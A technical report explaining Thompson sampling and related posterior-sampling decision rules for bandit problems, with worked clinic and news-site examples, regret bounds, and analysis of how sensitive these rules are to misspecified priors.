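# Posterior-Sampling Decision Rules and the Accuracy of the Learned Model

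## Choosing actions by sampling from a posterior, and the ways a model can be wrong

Posterior sampling is a method for making repeated decisions under uncertainty. An agent draws one or more possible environments at random from its beliefs about the environment it faces, then acts on what it drew. In the most common version, Thompson sampling, the agent makes one new draw for each decision and takes the action that is best in that draw. Other versions combine several draws into one choice, or draw a whole Markov decision process (MDP), an environment with states, where an action affects both the reward and the next state.

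Thompson (1933) proposed posterior sampling in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, as a way to divide experimental effort between two treatments in a clinical trial. Researchers mostly ignored the method for about eighty years, although several rediscovered it independently. Interest returned after two empirical studies in 2010 and 2011 showed that it performed well. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

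The agent's beliefs come from a model, and if the model is inaccurate, the agent samples from the wrong distribution. How much reward the agent loses as a result depends on what is wrong with the model and on how many decisions the agent makes with it.

### A bandit with two arms

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent makes H decisions, each time choosing one of K actions, or arms. The agent does not know the arms' mean rewards and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. For example, a clinic might choose between two treatments (K = 2), with a reward of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Suppose that treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 2 cures 90%, but the clinic does not know these rates.

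A Bayesian agent needs a prior and a likelihood to learn from its patients. The prior is the probability it gives each possible environment, here each possible pair of cure rates, before seeing data. The likelihood specifies how probable each observation is in a given environment. For example, if an arm's cure rate is θ, a recovery has probability θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives the posterior, the agent's beliefs after seeing data. Slivkins (2019) proves in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that the posterior depends only on which arms the agent tried and what it saw, not on the rule it used to choose arms.

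For success-or-failure rewards, a Beta distribution is the convenient prior. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every cure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A success adds 1 to the α of the arm that produced it, a failure adds 1 to its β, and beliefs about the other arm don't change. The table shows these updates for the first four patients. I calculated its numbers and the others for this clinic.

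| Latest result | Belief about arm 1 | Belief about arm 2 | Posterior means | Chance that Thompson sampling picks arm 1 / arm 2 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Arm 1 succeeds | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.33 |
| Arm 1 fails | Beta(2,2) | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Arm 2 succeeds | Beta(2,2) | Beta(2,1) | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
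| Arm 2 succeeds | Beta(2,2) | Beta(3,1) | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.80 |

The last column comes from drawing one cure rate for each arm and comparing them. In the bottom row, arm 2's draw from Beta(3,1) falls below x with probability x³. Averaging x³ over arm 1's distribution, Beta(2,2), gives 0.20, so arm 1 has the higher draw one time in five. This is also the posterior probability that arm 1 is the better treatment, which is why an older name for Thompson sampling is "probability matching". The agent draws a cure rate, not a simulated patient. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two, since a simulated patient would add the randomness of a single outcome to the agent's uncertainty about the arm.

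Regret measures how well the agent does. It is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action:

Regret(H) = Σ (mean reward of the best arm − mean reward of the arm chosen), summed over the H decisions.

Each patient who gets treatment 1 adds 0.3 to the clinic's regret. Regret for a fixed environment is the expected loss when the cure rates are held at particular values, such as 0.6 and 0.9. Bayesian regret averages that loss over environments drawn from the prior, so it can be small even if the agent does badly in an environment that is unlikely under the prior. An agent has linear regret if its loss grows in proportion to H, so that its average loss per decision never shrinks to zero.

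### Why random draws explore and the best guess gets stuck

The clinic's rule has no explicit instruction to explore, but it explores because the clinic's beliefs about untried arms are wide. Suppose arm 1 has cured 60 of 100 patients and nobody has tried arm 2. The draw for arm 1 will be close to 0.6, while the draw for arm 2 can land anywhere between 0 and 1 and will be the higher of the two about 40% of the time. If arm 2 then cures few patients, its distribution narrows around a low value and the agent rarely chooses it again.

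Russo and colleagues give an example in which an agent with flat priors chooses among three arms. It has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A cruder scheme that usually takes the apparent best arm and occasionally picks one uniformly at random would explore the second arm as often as the third, although a thousand trials have almost ruled out the second as the best.

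An alternative is the greedy rule, which always takes the arm with the highest posterior mean. If the clinic uses this rule and begins with arm 1, the first patient recovers with probability 0.6, which raises arm 1's posterior mean to 0.67 while arm 2's stays at 0.5. The clinic then keeps to arm 1 as long as successes outnumber failures. With a cure rate of 0.6, the chance that the number of failures never reaches the number of successes is 1 − 0.4/0.6, or one third. So with probability at least 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, the clinic never tries the better treatment, and its expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.3 × H = 0.06H, which grows linearly with H.

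A theorem in Slivkins's textbook shows that the problem is general. For two arms and any prior, if mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arm 1's prior mean exceeds arm 2's by d, then with probability at least d the greedy rule never tries arm 2. New data move the agent's estimate of arm 1's lead over arm 2, but on average they leave it at d. The estimated lead is zero or less when the agent first switches to arm 2, and at most 1 if it never switches. For the average to be d, the probability of never switching must therefore be at least d. When the two arms' priors are independent and have positive density everywhere, the greedy rule's Bayesian regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

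Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition under which greedy choice fails when the agent has a finite set of candidate reward functions and fits them by least squares. It fails if the set contains what they call a decoy, a candidate that gives the correct mean for the arm it ranks best, though another arm is truly better. For the clinic, "0.6 and 0.5" is a decoy for the true "0.6 and 0.9". An agent that believes the decoy will treat everyone with arm 1, see 60% recover, and have no reason to change its belief. If the clinic knew beforehand that the two rates sum to 1.5, it could exclude the decoy, and arm 1's results alone would show that arm 2 is better. Few problems come with such helpful information, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of such failure as the typical case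 for ordinary bandits, citing proofs from 2023 that it persists even with many initial samples of each arm.

### What Thompson sampling achieves with the right model

Suppose now that the likelihood is correct, that nature draws the environment from the very prior the agent uses, and that the agent computes its posterior exactly. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, proved that with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1

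Bayesian regret ≤ 2·min(K, H) + 4·√(K·H·(2 + 6·log H)),

whatever the prior, including priors under which one arm carries information about another. Since the bound grows roughly as √H, the loss per decision goes to zero. No rule can improve on the order √(K·H) in general, so only the logarithm is in question.

The proof shows where the correctness of the model comes in. Take any optimistic estimate U of each arm's mean, for instance the observed average plus a margin for error. Given the data, the arm that Thompson sampling plays and the arm that is truly best have the same probability distribution, because each is the best arm of an environment distributed according to the posterior. U therefore has the same expected value at both arms, and the expected regret of one decision splits into two parts:

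(U − true mean, at the arm played) + (true mean − U, at the best arm).

One part of the regret is the amount by which the optimistic estimate for the arm played exceeds that arm's true mean, and it shrinks like 1/√N after N plays of that arm. The other part is small because the true mean seldom exceeds an optimistic estimate. If the posterior is wrong, the argument fails at its first step, because the agent picks each arm with the probability its model assigns to that arm being best, which is no longer the actual probability.

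The formula's constants are loose. For two arms and 1,000 decisions, it gives about 1,180, which is more than the agent could lose. For a million decisions, it gives about 0.05 per decision. The arithmetic here and in the next paragraph is this report's own.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, later proved a much sharper bound. They showed that Bayesian regret is at most √(½·K·S·H), where S is the entropy of the best arm's identity under the prior. Entropy measures uncertainty, and here it ranges from zero when the agent is sure which arm is best to log K when all arms are equally likely to be best. The proof shows that the squared expected regret of a decision is at most K/2 times the information the decision yields about which arm is best. The agent can therefore incur large regret only while it is learning a lot about the best arm, and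 it can learn at most S in total. For two equally likely arms and 1,000 decisions, the bound is 26, or 0.026 per decision. If the agent begins 95% sure which arm is best, and that confidence is justified, the bound falls to 14.

These bounds compare the agent with someone who knows the best arm from the start. Thompson sampling can also be compared with the optimal learning policy. Guha and Munagala (2014), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, counted mistakes, meaning choices of any arm but the best, and conjectured that Thompson sampling's expected number of mistakes is at most twice the optimal policy's. They proved this for two arms and showed that the factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved the conjecture for any finite or countable number of arms and any horizon. They credit the proof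 to an early version of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model.

The factor of 2 can be derived from a single decision. Let q be the posterior probability of the arm most likely to be best. An agent that takes this arm errs with probability 1 − q. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is best, errs with probability at most 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q). Since 1 + q is at most 2, this is at most twice the first agent's error probability. In the bottom row of the clinic's table, the error probabilities are 0.20 for the first agent and 0.32 for Thompson sampling.

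The problem is harder over many decisions, because an early mistake can provide information. Sellke and Valiant use induction on the number of rounds left. In the key step, they draw two worlds independently from the posterior and swap every arm that the policy has not yet observed between them. If the arms are independent, the swap changes no probabilities.

The theorem thus assumes that the arms are independent under the prior. Two treatments that share an ingredient would violate this assumption, since results for one would be evidence about the other. The theorem also assumes that an arm changes only when the agent plays it and, like the regret bounds, that the agent's prior is correct. Every mistake counts equally, whether it adds 0.001 or 0.3 to the regret, so the theorem does not imply that Thompson sampling has at most twice the smallest possible regret.

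### Four sources of error

A prior or likelihood is misspecified if it differs from the one that generates the environment and the data. Errors can enter the agent's beliefs in four places.

- The prior can be wrong while the likelihood is right, as when the clinic starts from flat priors although most treatments of this kind cure nearly everyone.
- The agent can have the right prior and likelihood but compute the posterior only approximately, because the exact calculation would take too long.
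- The set of models can exclude the truth, so that every environment the agent considers possible is false.
- The agent can replace prior and likelihood with a learned predictor, such as a neural network trained to predict the next observation from those before it, which has some prediction error.

The ways a model can be wrong differ in whether more data help. If the likelihood is right and the prior excludes nothing, the data gradually correct the starting beliefs. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) studied Thompson sampling with Beta(1,1) priors on success-or-failure rewards. Its regret is of order √(K·H·log H) in any fixed environment, and in each particular environment it eventually grows only like log H. These bounds hold even if the environment was not drawn from Beta(1,1). Slivkins calls such a prior a "fake prior", meaning that it is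 a setting of the algorithm rather than a fact about the world. However, the guarantee is for flat priors, and a prior that nearly excludes the truth can take very long to correct.

If the set of models excludes the true one, no amount of data can add it. The assumption that the set includes the true model is called realizability, and the greedy-choice results of Slivkins and colleagues depend on it too. A simulation in the 2017 tutorial by Russo and colleagues shows a mild failure. A commuter learns which of many routes is fastest. The day's weather slows all roads together, but the commuter's model treats each road's delays as independent. Thompson sampling incurred substantially more regret with this model than with one that included the common causes.

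### Measuring the error and its effect

How much reward an agent loses by using a wrong model depends on how wrong the model is. One measure of this is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three possible environments, and prior P gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while prior Q gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is 0.1, which is the difference in the probability of the first environment, and no event has a larger difference. Let ε be the distance between two priors, and let B be the gap between the highest and lowest mean rewards. If an action's mean reward depends on the environment, its expected values under P and Q differ by at most ε·B, which is 0.1·B here.

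KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x.

For the two priors above, KL(P, Q) is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.030 (calculated for this report, like the examples below). KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric, since KL(Q, P) is about 0.032. By Pinsker's inequality, twice the square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, which here gives 0.02 ≤ 0.030.

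A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If P gives some environment a probability of 0.01 and Q gives it zero, the total variation distance may be only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because Q rules out something that can happen. KL divergence also adds up over independent observations, whereas total variation distance cannot exceed 1. If a model sets a cure rate at 0.5 when the true rate is 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.02 per patient and 2 over a hundred patients.

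Sensitivity is how much a rule's actions or rewards change when a nearby model replaces its own. It compares the rule with itself under the right model, not with the best possible policy, so low sensitivity alone doesn't show that a rule is good. A clinic that gives every patient treatment 1 regardless of the evidence has a sensitivity of zero, but it loses 0.3 per patient forever. Sensitivity is useful when combined with a bound on the rule's loss under the right model. If Thompson sampling would lose at most 26 over 1,000 decisions with the right prior, and the wrong prior lowers its expected reward by at most 10 in the same environments, then its total expected loss is at most 36.

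## Combining several posterior samples into one choice

Thompson sampling draws one environment for each decision. An agent can also draw several environments and combine them into one choice, and the way it combines them affects how much an error in its posterior changes what it does. Suppose that for a single decision the agent draws k environments independently from its posterior, and that each draw is a list with one mean reward for every arm. Three simple rules for choosing an arm are:

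- Take the arm with the highest mean reward found in any of the k draws. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, call this rule k-shot Thompson sampling.
- Average each arm's mean reward over the k draws and take the arm with the highest average.
- Find the best arm in each draw and take the arm that wins the most draws, as in a vote.

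With k = 1, all three rules are the same as Thompson sampling, but with more draws they can lead to different choices. Suppose a clinic draws cure rates of 50% and 40% for its two treatments, then 60% and 50%, then 30% and 70%. Treatment 2 is chosen by the highest single draw (70%) and by the average (53% against 47%), but treatment 1 is chosen by vote because it has the higher cure rate in two of the three draws.

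### The n-Monte Carlo property

To compare such rules, imagine two agents that use the same rule and have seen the same data, but started from different priors and so hold different posteriors, P and Q. Let δ be the total variation distance between P and Q. Simchowitz and colleagues call a rule n-Monte Carlo if, for every pair of priors and every possible history,

TV(action chosen under P, action chosen under Q) ≤ n · TV(P, Q) = n·δ,

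where TV stands for total variation distance. The constant n is a cap on the rule's sensitivity. If n = 1 and the posteriors are 0.01 apart, the probability of choosing any given arm differs by at most 0.01 between the two agents. The expected reward of the decision then differs by at most n·δ·B, where B is the range of mean rewards. Over a run of decisions the differences build up, because agents that act differently also collect different data.

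Some rules have no finite cap. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a rule that always takes a particular arm if the prior gives any nonzero probability to that arm being best. If one agent gives this a probability of zero and another gives it one in a million, their posteriors are almost identical, yet the second agent always takes the arm and the first may never take it. The constant n would have to be at least a million, and a smaller probability would require a larger n, without limit.

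### Why k samples give a cap of k

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any rule that uses the posterior only through k independent samples is k-Monte Carlo, however it combines them. The rule may also add randomness, for instance to break ties, as long as that randomness does not depend on the posterior.

In the proof, the two agents draw their environments jointly. Suppose the earlier priors, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (P) and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (Q), are now the posteriors, with δ = 0.1. The two distributions share 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 of their probability. With probability 0.9, both agents receive the same environment, chosen in the proportions 4 : 3 : 2. With probability 0.1, the first agent receives environment 1 and the second receives environment 3. Each agent still draws with its own probabilities, but the two draws differ only one time in ten. Such a joint draw, called a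 maximal coupling, exists for any two distributions, and the draws differ with probability exactly δ.

If the agents repeat the joint draw k times independently, all k pairs agree with probability (1 − δ)^k. The chance that at least one pair differs is therefore 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is at most k·δ. With three draws and δ = 0.1, this chance is 0.271 and the bound is 0.3.

If all k pairs of draws agree, both agents have the same list of environments, and with the same tie-breaking coin they choose the same arm. Their actions can differ only if at least one pair disagrees, so the probability of any action differs between the agents by at most k·δ. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which applying the same procedure to two random inputs cannot increase the total variation distance between them.

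The result covers all three rules above and softer ones, such as choosing arms at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with their summed draws. For k = 1, it implies that Thompson sampling is 1-Monte Carlo. The same paper uses a two-arm problem to show that the cap cannot be lowered for k-shot Thompson sampling. One agent is certain that arm 1 pays 0.5 and arm 2 pays nothing. The other assigns probability δ to arm 2 paying 1. The first agent never takes arm 2, while the second takes it whenever at least one of its k draws is favorable, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^k. For small δ, this is almost exactly k·δ.

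### More samples raise the cap

Averaging several samples reduces the randomness of the draws, but it cannot correct an error in the distribution they come from, so it does not protect an agent from a bad model. The theorem limits how sensitive these rules are to such an error, but the limit rises with k and is therefore lowest for a single sample. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that rules with a large n can be more sensitive to incorrect priors.

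The cap describes the worst case over all pairs of posteriors, and a rule can be far less sensitive for a particular pair. Suppose arm 1 pays 0.5 for certain, while arm 2 pays 1 with posterior probability p and otherwise 0. The agent makes k = 11 draws. The highest-draw rule picks arm 2 if arm 2 pays 1 in at least one draw, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^11. Arm 2's average exceeds 0.5 if it pays 1 in at least 6 of the 11 draws, so the highest-average and majority-vote rules are the same here. The table gives the probability of choosing arm 2. Its numbers, and those in the examples below unless a source is named, were calculated for this reference.

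| p | One draw | Highest of 11 draws | Average of 11 draws, or vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.686 | 0.0003 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.722 | 0.0005 |
| Change | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.0002 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9995 | 0.500 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.9996 | 0.527 |
| Change | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.027 |

In both comparisons the posteriors are 0.01 apart, so the cap for 11 draws is 0.11. All of the changes are well below this cap, and which rule is most sensitive depends on p.

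When a rule combines 11 draws, each favorable with probability p, one draw affects the choice only if the other ten have not already settled it. Under the highest-draw rule, this happens when none of the other ten is favorable, which has probability (1 − p)^10. That is 0.35 at p = 0.10 but only 0.001 at p = 0.50, where at least one of the other ten is almost always favorable. Under the vote, it happens when the other ten split five against five, which has probability 0.0015 at p = 0.10 and 0.25 at p = 0.50. Because any of the 11 draws can be decisive, the choice probability changes with p at 11 times these rates. The result for the highest-draw rule is 3.8 at p = 0.10 and 0.01 at p = 0.50, and for the vote it is 0.016 at p = 0.10 and 2.7 at p = 0.50. With a single draw, the choice probability equals p, so the rate is 1 at every p.

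As k grows, the vote turns into a hard switch at p = 0.5. One draw decides the vote only when the others split evenly. The probability of an even split falls like 1/√k, but the number of draws that could be decisive grows like k, so the rate of change at p = 0.5 grows like √k, from 2.7 with 11 draws to 8.0 with 101 and 25 with 1,001. At p = 0.45, the vote picks arm 2 with probability 0.37 for 11 draws, 0.16 for 101 and less than 0.001 for 1,001. In the limit it always picks arm 1 below 0.5 and arm 2 above, so an arbitrarily small error in the posterior can reverse the choice if p is near 0.5, and no finite n remains. The rule that uses the highest draw switches at p = 0 instead. With enough draws, it picks arm 2 for any p above zero, just like the rule that reacts to any prior mass.

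### How far apart batches of draws can be

The factors of k and √k in this example also appear in general bounds for independent draws. The sensitivity of any rule that uses only the k draws is at most the distance between the two distributions of whole batches. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that this distance is at most k·δ and, as long as √k·δ is below 1, at least about 0.18·√k·δ. The distance can grow at either rate. If a favorable draw has a probability of 0.01 under one posterior and 0 under the other, the distance between batches of 100 draws is 0.63. If the probabilities are instead 0.505 and 0.495, the distance between single draws is still 0.01, but the distance between batches of 100 is at most 0.1.

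For draws with two outcomes, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers the whole range. If p and q are the probabilities of a favorable draw under the two posteriors, the distance between batches is, up to a constant factor,

min{ 1, k·|p − q|, √k·|p − q| / √((p + q)·(2 − p − q)) }.

When favorable draws are so rare that most batches contain none, the term with k is the smaller one, and a single favorable draw is strong evidence about which posterior produced the batch. When the probability of a favorable draw is near one half, the square root in the denominator is close to 1 and the distance grows like √k, because variation in the number of favorable draws hides most of the difference. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) derives a similar growth rate from KL divergence. If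 the two probabilities are equally far above and below one half and differ by δ < 1/2, the KL divergence is at most 4δ² for one draw and 4kδ² for the batch. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most δ·√(2k).

If each of 11 draws favors arm 2 with probability p, the majority vote is the rule most sensitive to a rise in p from 0.50 to 0.51. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.11, the most sensitive rule is to choose arm 2 when at least two draws favor it. That rule's probability of choosing arm 2 rises by 0.043, compared with 0.036 for the rule that uses the highest draw.

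### Where the average and the vote part ways

The average and the vote agree in the table only because arm 1's reward is exactly 0.5. If that reward is 0.3 instead, the average selects arm 2 when at least 4 of the 11 draws favor it, while the vote still requires 6. The rules differ because the vote counts how often each arm wins but ignores how much larger its reward is. With p = 0.4 and very many draws, the average settles on arm 2, whose expected reward is 0.4, and the vote settles on arm 1, whose reward is 0.3.

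The average can also select an arm that is never the best. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Arm A gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, arm B does the reverse, and arm C gives 0.6 in both. Thompson sampling, the highest draw and the vote never select arm C, because it is not the best arm in either environment. The average of 11 draws selects it when the draws split six to five between the environments, which happens 45% of the time. With many more draws, the average almost always selects arm C, which is the best choice for a single decision.

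As the number of posterior draws grows, their average approaches the posterior mean, and the rule becomes greedy. *Epsilon-Greedy Thompson Sampling to Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses this averaging to search for the minimum of an unknown function. Each draw is an entire random function, and the number of functions averaged sets the balance between exploring with a single draw and relying on what the agent already knows through the posterior mean.

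Averaging too many draws brings back the greedy rule's tendency to get stuck. In the problem where arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5, the agent learns nothing from arm 1 because it gives the same reward in both environments. If p = 0.3, an agent using one draw tries arm 2 with probability 0.3 at each decision. Averaging 11 draws lowers this probability to 0.08, and averaging 101 draws lowers it to less than one in 10,000.

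### What an agent gains from the highest draw

The highest draw has the opposite bias. When the agent knows little about an arm, the arm's draws are widely spread, and the highest is likely to exceed its true mean. The rule thus resembles an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate equal to the observed average plus a margin for uncertainty. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) uses the same effect in MDPs. If each draw is optimistic with some fixed probability, the chance that none is optimistic shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, so a fairly small batch is enough to make at least one optimistic draw likely.

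In *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) try to save computation when there are many arms. Their agent draws a batch of values for each arm, keeps the highest, and makes new draws for that arm only when it has new data about it. The batch size depends on a setting between 0 and 1. At 0, regret in a fixed environment grows like log H, and their formula gives batches of about 200,000 draws for 100,000 decisions. At 1, regret grows like the square of log H and the batches shrink to about 190 draws, but the agent also draws from a distribution wider than its posterior. Drawing the maximum directly instead of generating the whole batch saves time but doesn't change the choice probabilities, and hence the sensitivity. For a fresh batch of 200,000 posterior draws, the cap on sensitivity is 200,000, which guarantees nothing unless the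 posteriors are less than 0.000005 apart. In simulations from 2024 with 20 arms, the method did not beat the best existing rules, and Hu and colleagues note that less exploration tends to work better in practice.

The choice between these rules depends on the number of decisions remaining as well as on sensitivity. At p = 0.10, the expected reward of the next decision is 0.50 with the vote, 0.46 with one draw and 0.23 with the highest of 11 draws. But a single try of arm 2 reveals whether it pays 1 or 0. If at least ten decisions remain, an agent that tries arm 2 immediately and then keeps the better arm has a higher expected total reward than one that stays with arm 1.

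An agent can also lower its sensitivity by ignoring its model, as the clinic that gives everyone treatment 1 does, or by ignoring it part of the time. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between taking arm 1 and Thompson sampling, its cap is 0.5, half that of Thompson sampling. Even when it is correctly certain that arm 2 yields a reward of 1, it loses 0.25 per decision on average.

### A rule that looks one step ahead

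The rules so far explore only because an uncertain arm might turn out to be the best. Simchowitz and colleagues also analyze a rule that estimates what the agent would learn from each arm, which they call two-step receding horizon control, or 2-RHC. For every arm a, the agent carries out these steps k1 times:

1. Draw an environment from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a reward for arm a in that environment.
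3. Update the posterior as if arm a had really paid that reward.
4. Draw k2 environments from the updated posterior, average each arm's mean reward over them, and note the highest average.

The score of arm a is the sum, over the k1 repetitions, of

(1 − w) · (mean reward of arm a in step 1) + w · (highest average in step 4),

and the agent takes the arm with the highest score. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the agent ignores what it might learn, and the rule is the highest average again, with k1 separate draws for each arm. At w = 1 only the value of the next choice counts. This is a sampled version of the knowledge gradient, a rule that picks the arm whose result should most improve the decision after it.

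In the problem with p = 0.10, trying arm 2 has a 0.1 probability of showing that it pays 1, and otherwise the agent returns to arm 1. The expected reward of its next choice is then 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. Trying arm 1 teaches the agent nothing, so the expected reward of its next choice stays at 0.5. With w = 1 and exact calculation, the agent therefore tries arm 2, as it does for every p strictly between 0 and 1. For any w, the exact rule switches abruptly from arm 1 to arm 2 at p = (1 − w)/(2 − w). This threshold falls from 1/2 at w = 0 to 1/3 at w = 0.5 and 0 at w = 1.

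Sampling softens the switch, and the rule with finite k1 and k2 does have a cap. For |A| arms, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it is n-Monte Carlo with

n = |A| · k1 · (2·k2 + 3).

The proof for k independent samples does not apply directly, because the draws in step 4 come from a posterior that depends on a simulated reward. For one arm and one repetition, two agents whose current posteriors are δ apart simulate rewards with the same likelihood, so the distributions of their simulated rewards are at most δ apart. Once they update on a simulated reward, their posteriors are at most 2δ apart on average. For a given simulated reward, the environment from step 1 and the k2 environments from step 4 are k2 + 1 independent draws from the updated posterior, and each adds at most 2δ. Adding the δ for the reward itself gives (2·k2 + 3)·δ. The agent repeats the procedure k1 times for each of |A|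 arms, which gives the remaining factors.

The argument requires the agents to share a likelihood and differ only in their priors. If the likelihood were wrong too, the simulated rewards would add an error that δ does not measure.

The constant n grows quickly. The 2021 simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, in which looking ahead earned more than Thompson sampling, used 20 arms and k1 = k2 = 10, so n = 20 · 10 · 23 = 4,600. Since two probabilities can differ by at most 1, a cap of 4,600 times the distance between the two posteriors restricts the agent's choices only if that distance is less than about 0.0002.

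## A slightly wrong prior over a short run of decisions

A news site that recommends articles to a new visitor may get only about ten chances before the visitor leaves. It learns little about the visitor in that time, so its choices depend heavily on the prior it formed from other readers. Simchowitz and colleagues use this example to motivate a bound on how much a small error in the prior can reduce performance.

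Let P be the distribution from which visitors really come, and let Q be the prior that the site uses, at a total variation distance of ε from P. The bound compares two agents that follow the same rule and use the same, correct likelihood. Both face environments drawn from P, but one starts with P as its prior and the other with Q. If the rule is n-Monte Carlo (its action probabilities differ by at most n times the distance between the two agents' posteriors), and if the highest and lowest mean rewards never differ by more than B, then

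|expected total reward with prior P − expected total reward with prior Q| ≤ 2nH²εB.

For Thompson sampling, n = 1. Suppose every article has a click probability between 0 and 0.2, so B = 0.2. With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two agents' expected clicks per visitor differ by at most 0.4. (Worked numbers in this section are this reference's own arithmetic unless a source is named.) The number of articles does not appear in the bound. The theorem holds for priors of any form, including those under which a click on one article is evidence about another.

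### Why the bound contains H twice

The proof compares the two agents in the same environment. As long as they share a history, their next actions under a maximal coupling differ with probability at most n times the distance between the posteriors. The probability that the two runs ever differ is therefore at most n times the sum, over the H decisions, of the expected distance between the posteriors.

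The posteriors start ε apart, but some data can move them much further apart. Suppose P gives a probability of 0.01 to readers who click only on chess articles, while Q rules such readers out and otherwise agrees with P. If the clicks identify a chess reader, the agent with prior P becomes certain that the reader is one, while the agent with prior Q still gives this a probability of zero, so their posteriors are 1 apart. But only one reader in a hundred is a chess reader, so if the clicks always show whether a reader is one, the average distance is still 0.01.

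Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the "fundamental de-conditioning lemma". If the priors are ε apart and the likelihood is shared, the posteriors are on average at most 2ε apart at every decision. The average is over the histories that the agent with prior P produces in environments drawn from P. The proof uses three joint distributions of environment and history:

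- In the actual distribution, the environment comes from P and the history follows from it.
- In the believed distribution, the environment comes from Q and the history follows from it in the same way.
- In the mixed distribution, the history comes from the actual distribution, and the environment is then drawn from the posterior that Q gives for that history.

The actual and believed distributions are exactly ε apart because they differ only in the prior over environments. The mixed and believed distributions differ only in how often each history occurs. This difference is also at most ε, since ignoring the environment cannot increase the distance between two distributions. By the triangle inequality, the actual and mixed distributions are at most 2ε apart. Each history is equally likely under both, so the distance between them is the average distance between the two posteriors.

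The step of the proof that puts the actual and believed distributions ε apart assumes a correct likelihood. If the likelihood were wrong, the two distributions over histories would differ even in the same environment, and the difference would grow with the amount of data. For example, if a model sets a cure rate at 0.5 when the true rate is 0.6, its predicted distribution for the results of 100 patients is nearly 0.7 from the true one in total variation distance, even if its prior is perfect.

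By the lemma, each decision adds at most 2nε to the probability that the runs separate, so that probability is at most 2nHε over the whole run. If the runs separate, the agents' total rewards differ by at most HB. Multiplying the two bounds gives 2nH²εB. One factor of H is the number of decisions at which the runs can separate, and the other is the maximum number of decisions whose rewards can differ as a result.

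The second count is higher than necessary, because agents that separate at decision 90 of 100 can differ only in the last eleven rewards. Counting only the remaining decisions gives nεB·H(H+1), roughly half the published bound.

### How small the error must be

No agent can lose more than HB over H decisions, so the bound is informative only if 2nH²εB < HB, which means ε < 1/(2nH). The table shows some cases with B = 1.

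| Decisions (H) | Samples per decision (k = n) | ε | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss | Bound is informative for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.01 | 22 | 10 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 20 | 100 | 0.005 |

With an error of 0.01, the theorem gives a useful guarantee for ten decisions of Thompson sampling but no guarantee for a hundred. It also gives no guarantee for ten decisions if the agent combines 11 draws each time.

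An error of ε = 0.01 is already small. If an arm's mean reward has a normal prior, this error means the agent has misplaced the prior's center by 2.5% of a standard deviation. If the agent is equally wrong about 20 independent arms, it can misplace each center by only about 0.6% of a standard deviation before the total distance reaches 0.01.

### Mean rewards without a fixed range

A normal prior sets no limit on the mean rewards, so there is no B. Simchowitz and colleagues cover this case by assuming that each arm's mean reward is sub-Gaussian, so that its probability of lying more than t from its prior mean is at most 2·exp(−t²/(2σ²)). With K arms, the bound becomes

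2nH²ε · (D + σ·(8 + 5·√(log(K²/min{1, 2nHε})))),

where D is the gap between the highest and lowest prior means under P.

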